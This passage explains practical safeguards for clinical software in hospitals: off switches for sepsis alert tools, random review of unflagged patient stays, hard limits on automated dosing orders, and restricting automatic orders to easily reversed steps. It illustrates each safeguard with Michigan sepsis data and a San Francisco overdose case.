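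**An off switch** is useful when a tool starts to do more harm than good, as when the COVID-19 pandemic led to a flood of sepsis alerts for nurses. Someone with the authority to use it needs to be on duty at all hours, and staff need to be able to work without the tool. If a radiology department has used the time saved by AI to read more scans, its manager has a strong reason to leave a doubtful tool running. A hospital can test whether it can use the off switch by scheduling a few days without the software each year, which also gives doctors practice.

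**Monitoring of outcomes** is meant to find harm that nobody reports. Counting alerts shows whether the software is running, but a hospital also has to review patients the software didn't flag. In the 2021 Michigan data, 5.4% of stays without an alert involved sepsis. A doctor who reviewed 200 of those stays at random would have expected to find about 11 missed cases, and could then have checked whether each patient was treated late or harmed. Such reviews would provide the evidence that "tolerate and improve" depends on.

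**Limits on automatic orders** protect patients when every reviewer is busy or misled. In San Francisco, the ordering software warned about a dose 38½ times too high but let the doctor continue. A rule that blocked any dose more than four times the usual one, unless a second clinician calculated it separately, would have stopped that order at the first step. It would not stop the overdose for the child whose weight in pounds was entered as kilograms, because 2.2 times the right dose is under the limit. A very low limit would block some unusual but correct orders, and staff might start approving exceptions without checking them.

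A hospital can also restrict automatic orders to steps that are easy to undo. After a sepsis alert, for example, software might order a lactate test but leave antibiotics and fluids to a doctor. If every alert in the Michigan study had triggered such a test, 6,128 people without sepsis would have had an extra blood test. That would burden the laboratory, but it would endanger the patients much less than 6,128 courses of antibiotics.
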